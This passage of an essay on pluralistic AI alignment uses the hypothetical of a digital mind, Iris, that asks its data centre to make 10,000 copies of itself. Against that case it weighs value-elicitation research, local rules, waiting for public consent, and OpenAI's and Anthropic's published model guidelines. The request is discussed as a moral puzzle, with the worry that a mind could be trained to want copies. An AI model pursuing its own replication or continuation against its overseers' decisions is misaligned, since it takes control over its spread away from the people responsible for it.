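This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Americans agree about abortion. Two people can agree that a chatbot should help a frightened girl think, while one wants abortion banned and the other doesn't. Some of the agreement may come from the stories, because the researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. About 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% gained respect for the other participants. The reported results don't include participants' verdicts on abortion before and after, so we can't tell whether those verdicts moved closer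 together.

The values also might not carry over to a case like Iris's. Participants were about as likely to pick a card written for another of the three questions (38.3%) as one written for their own (38.2%). But the software chose which cards to show partly by how closely they matched each participant's own value, so those cards were likely to seem relevant whichever question they came from. All three questions were also about fairly ordinary matters, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some situations may be too unusual for known values to guide a model.

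In the interviews, people describe what they attended to in choices they have made. Nobody has decided whether to copy a mind, although a participant might draw on having a child or taking in a refugee. Those experiences suggest different things to attend to. The graph would need someone to judge which is wiser when copying a mind, and the closest thing to an expert would be a mind that had already been copied.

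### Keeping the disagreement visible

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that reflect a range of human values instead of one average. A system might explain several views of Iris's request, adapt its answer to each user's values, or give each verdict about as often as the public does. Any of these would improve on the language models that kept giving the same verdict about quarrels that divided people evenly.

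However, they work better for advice than for action. If a town councillor asks about digital minds, the system can explain why people disagree, but the data centre has to either make the copies or not. It could decide by a lottery weighted by public support, but neither side is likely to accept that when it considers one of the outcomes a catastrophe.

Another option is to let different places follow different rules. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and a small group of utilitarians gets the other galaxies. On a smaller scale, one country could allow copying and another ban it. This option depends on people caring mainly about what happens near them. But anyone who regards the copies as slaves will object wherever the copies are, as people once objected to slavery abroad.

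Pluralists therefore need limits, and the limits are controversial too. Levine and colleagues want people to be able to steer their personal AI systems towards their own values, as long as the systems don't severely harm others. That works when people agree about what counts as harm. If Iris's owner orders the system to delete an unwanted copy, some people will see it as tidying up a disk and others as killing.

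### Waiting and asking people

When a decision is new and people are divided, the cautious course is to avoid doing anything they can't undo and let them decide later. Yudkowsky's early rules similarly required more agreement to act than to stop something. For Iris, refusing now looks easier to reverse than agreeing, because the company could still make the copies next year, whereas deleting 10,000 running copies might be a mass killing.

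Waiting has drawbacks, though, and people disagree about how serious they are. A year's delay means 10,000 fewer years of happy life, but only if the copies can feel. The delay could also become permanent if the company planned to shut Iris down. Saving Iris's files without running them might keep the choice open, but someone would then have to decide whether an indefinite pause harms Iris.

Returning the question to people also means deciding whom to ask. The company owns the computers, the town needs the electricity, and a precedent about copying minds could affect everyone. A system that consulted all of them on every unfamiliar decision would get little done, so this approach suits rare, high-stakes decisions.

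A system that waits for objections may also miss some of the beings with the most at stake. Forethought points out that many groups won better treatment by speaking up for themselves, which neither chickens nor people who don't exist can do. Developers could even design digital minds that never complain about servitude. If Iris's makers earned money from each copy and so trained it to want copies, its request for them would be weak evidence that copying was good for it.

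### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's published approach is mostly about whose instructions its models should follow. In a March 2026 explanation of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. Models should follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that it would otherwise be judging moral questions for everyone on a very broad scale.

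A model that ran Iris's data centre under this approach would presumably refuse to make the copies if the company had forbidden them, even if it predicted that most people would approve on reflection. The approach determines whom the model obeys, but the company still has to answer the original moral question. Klingefjord and colleagues object to relying on operators' intentions in general, because competition can push operators towards harmful uses. An election campaign, for example, might want a model that is as persuasive as possible, whatever the effect on public debate.

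OpenAI treats conversation about contested subjects differently from action. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) stressed customisation and users' freedom to explore and debate ideas, within safety limits. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, that version emphasised neutrality and multiple perspectives on controversial topics. This approach would help a user understand the dispute about Iris, but it wouldn't settle whether a model should make the copies.

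Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, leaves more to the model's judgment. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Claude is supposed to weigh competing values with little instruction on how to do so, while staying reticent on contested political and social questions. The analysis also describes the constitution's values as strongly Western and liberal, with an emphasis on privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing.

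Those values could support either answer to Iris. Respect for self-determination favours granting the request, if Iris is capable of it. But under the constitution, Claude should also resist "problematic concentrations of power", and giving 10,000 copies of one mind a vote each might create one. The constitution's support for human oversight would be a reason to ask people first. Anthropic says the document reflects its current thinking, including about AI consciousness, and will change (Fortune, 2026). A model that follows it would probably have to handle Iris's request without a settled view on whether Iris can feel anything.
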